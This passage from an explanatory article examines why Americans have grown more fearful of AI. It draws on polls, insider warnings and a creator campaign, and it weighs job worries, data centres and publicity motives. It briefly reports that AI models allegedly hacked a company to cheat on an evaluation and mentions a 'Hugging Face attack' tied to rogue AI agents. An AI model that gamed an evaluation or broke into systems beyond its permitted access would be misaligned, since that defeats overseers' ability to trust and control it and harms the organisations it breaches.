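Insiders' warnings spread through the press first. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had long avoided speaking out for fear of seeming alarmist. "Now there's a bit of a dam break," he said, as quoted in The Irish Times. Senators as politically far apart as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations. Reuters's report on the September poll also mentioned Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, so readers saw the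 warnings again alongside the public's reaction.

Pollsters also followed the news. Quinnipiac introduced its question on human survival by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Such new questions produce striking headlines but have no earlier results to compare with, so long-standing worry can look like a sudden surge.

Online video brought the warnings to people who might never read about a resignation. #TeamHuman is a campaign by popular creators, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. Its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks visitors to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign calls on governments to track specialised AI chips and create an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy.

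The statement openly relies on experts. The campaign's page cites the heads of four AI companies and the more than 1,300 employees who signed Pacing the Frontier. The employees' request for the ability to slow down has become a simpler demand to "slow down AI". Some details have also changed. The creator of the channel Joseph's Machines wrote that he signed because AI models had hacked a company "just to cheat on their evaluation", which is the explanation most people accepted before investigators found a more complicated one.

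The campaign advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total. That total counts someone five times if they follow five of the channels, and Rober alone accounts for 83 million. Subscribing to a channel is also very different from signing a statement. Other creators signed for reasons unrelated to loss of control. Lindsay Nikole mentioned the environment and critical thinking, and Jenny Hoyos mentioned misinformation. The campaign also claims on its page that 68 per cent of voters back a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, which is 20 points higher than support for a pause in Politico's poll. No poll has yet compared people who saw the campaign's videos with similar people who did not.

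### Jobs, data centres and other explanations

Fear of job losses could explain much of the recent pessimism. Pew found that 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. In Gallup's polls, which ask about the next 10 years, the share rose from 73 per cent in 2025 to 79 per cent in 2026. According to CBS News, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. But jobs cannot explain all of the pessimism, because YouGov found in mid-2025 that concern about extinction had risen while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry.

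Greater use of AI has not reassured people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. In YouGov's 2024 survey, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36 per cent overall. They may have learned something alarming, or worried people may read more about AI. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally.

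Data centres give people a local reason to object to AI. In YouGov's May–June poll, 60 per cent opposed building one in their community, and by October about two-thirds opposed new ones anywhere in the country, according to the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll. The share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in education also rose, from 54 per cent in April 2025 to 64 per cent in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

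Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that 57 per cent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. Asked to explain why in their own words, 27 per cent of this group mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 18 per cent false information and 17 per cent people's ability to control AI. Only about a tenth of all adults therefore mentioned control, the issue that most concerns AI safety campaigners.

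The Hugging Face attack may have changed that. In October, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger that ABC reported. The attack's effect on opinion is hard to separate from that of insiders, because Coxon and others cited it in their warnings. The attack made those warnings harder to dismiss as speculation, and the warnings may have kept many people from taking it for an ordinary data breach.

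### Are the warnings publicity?

Some critics think AI companies benefit from frightening people. A company that calls its model dangerously powerful is also telling investors and business customers that the model is powerful, and it may make itself look like the responsible choice. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, an article on the news site Futurism, Landymore (2026) treated Politico's poll as a sign that the public was "buying" what AI leaders said about their technology. Trump went further and called the warnings a "hoax".

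The argument is strongest against executives. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public when their chief executives called for a slowdown in September. However, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса*, an article on the Politico poll, that Altman had ruled out a share sale by OpenAI in 2026 because of safety questions. Delaying a sale is costly, which makes advertising a less likely motive.

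Publicity is a poor explanation for warnings from employees who give something up to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares to stay free to criticise the company, and if he had lost them, he could not have profited from its publicity. The Hugging Face attack can't be dismissed as publicity either, because the victim detected it before OpenAI had said anything. If the warnings were meant to make the public like AI companies, they have failed. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent in 2026, and from 30 to 20 per cent among adults under 30.

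A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. The digital rights group Fight for the Future took this position in *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement published two days after Dario Amodei's September essay. Many Americans seem to agree. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 47 per cent must have held both opinions. Trust in the executives cannot explain those people's fear. But an admission from a company they distrust may still have frightened them, much as the criminal in Walster's experiment persuaded people when he argued for stronger courts.
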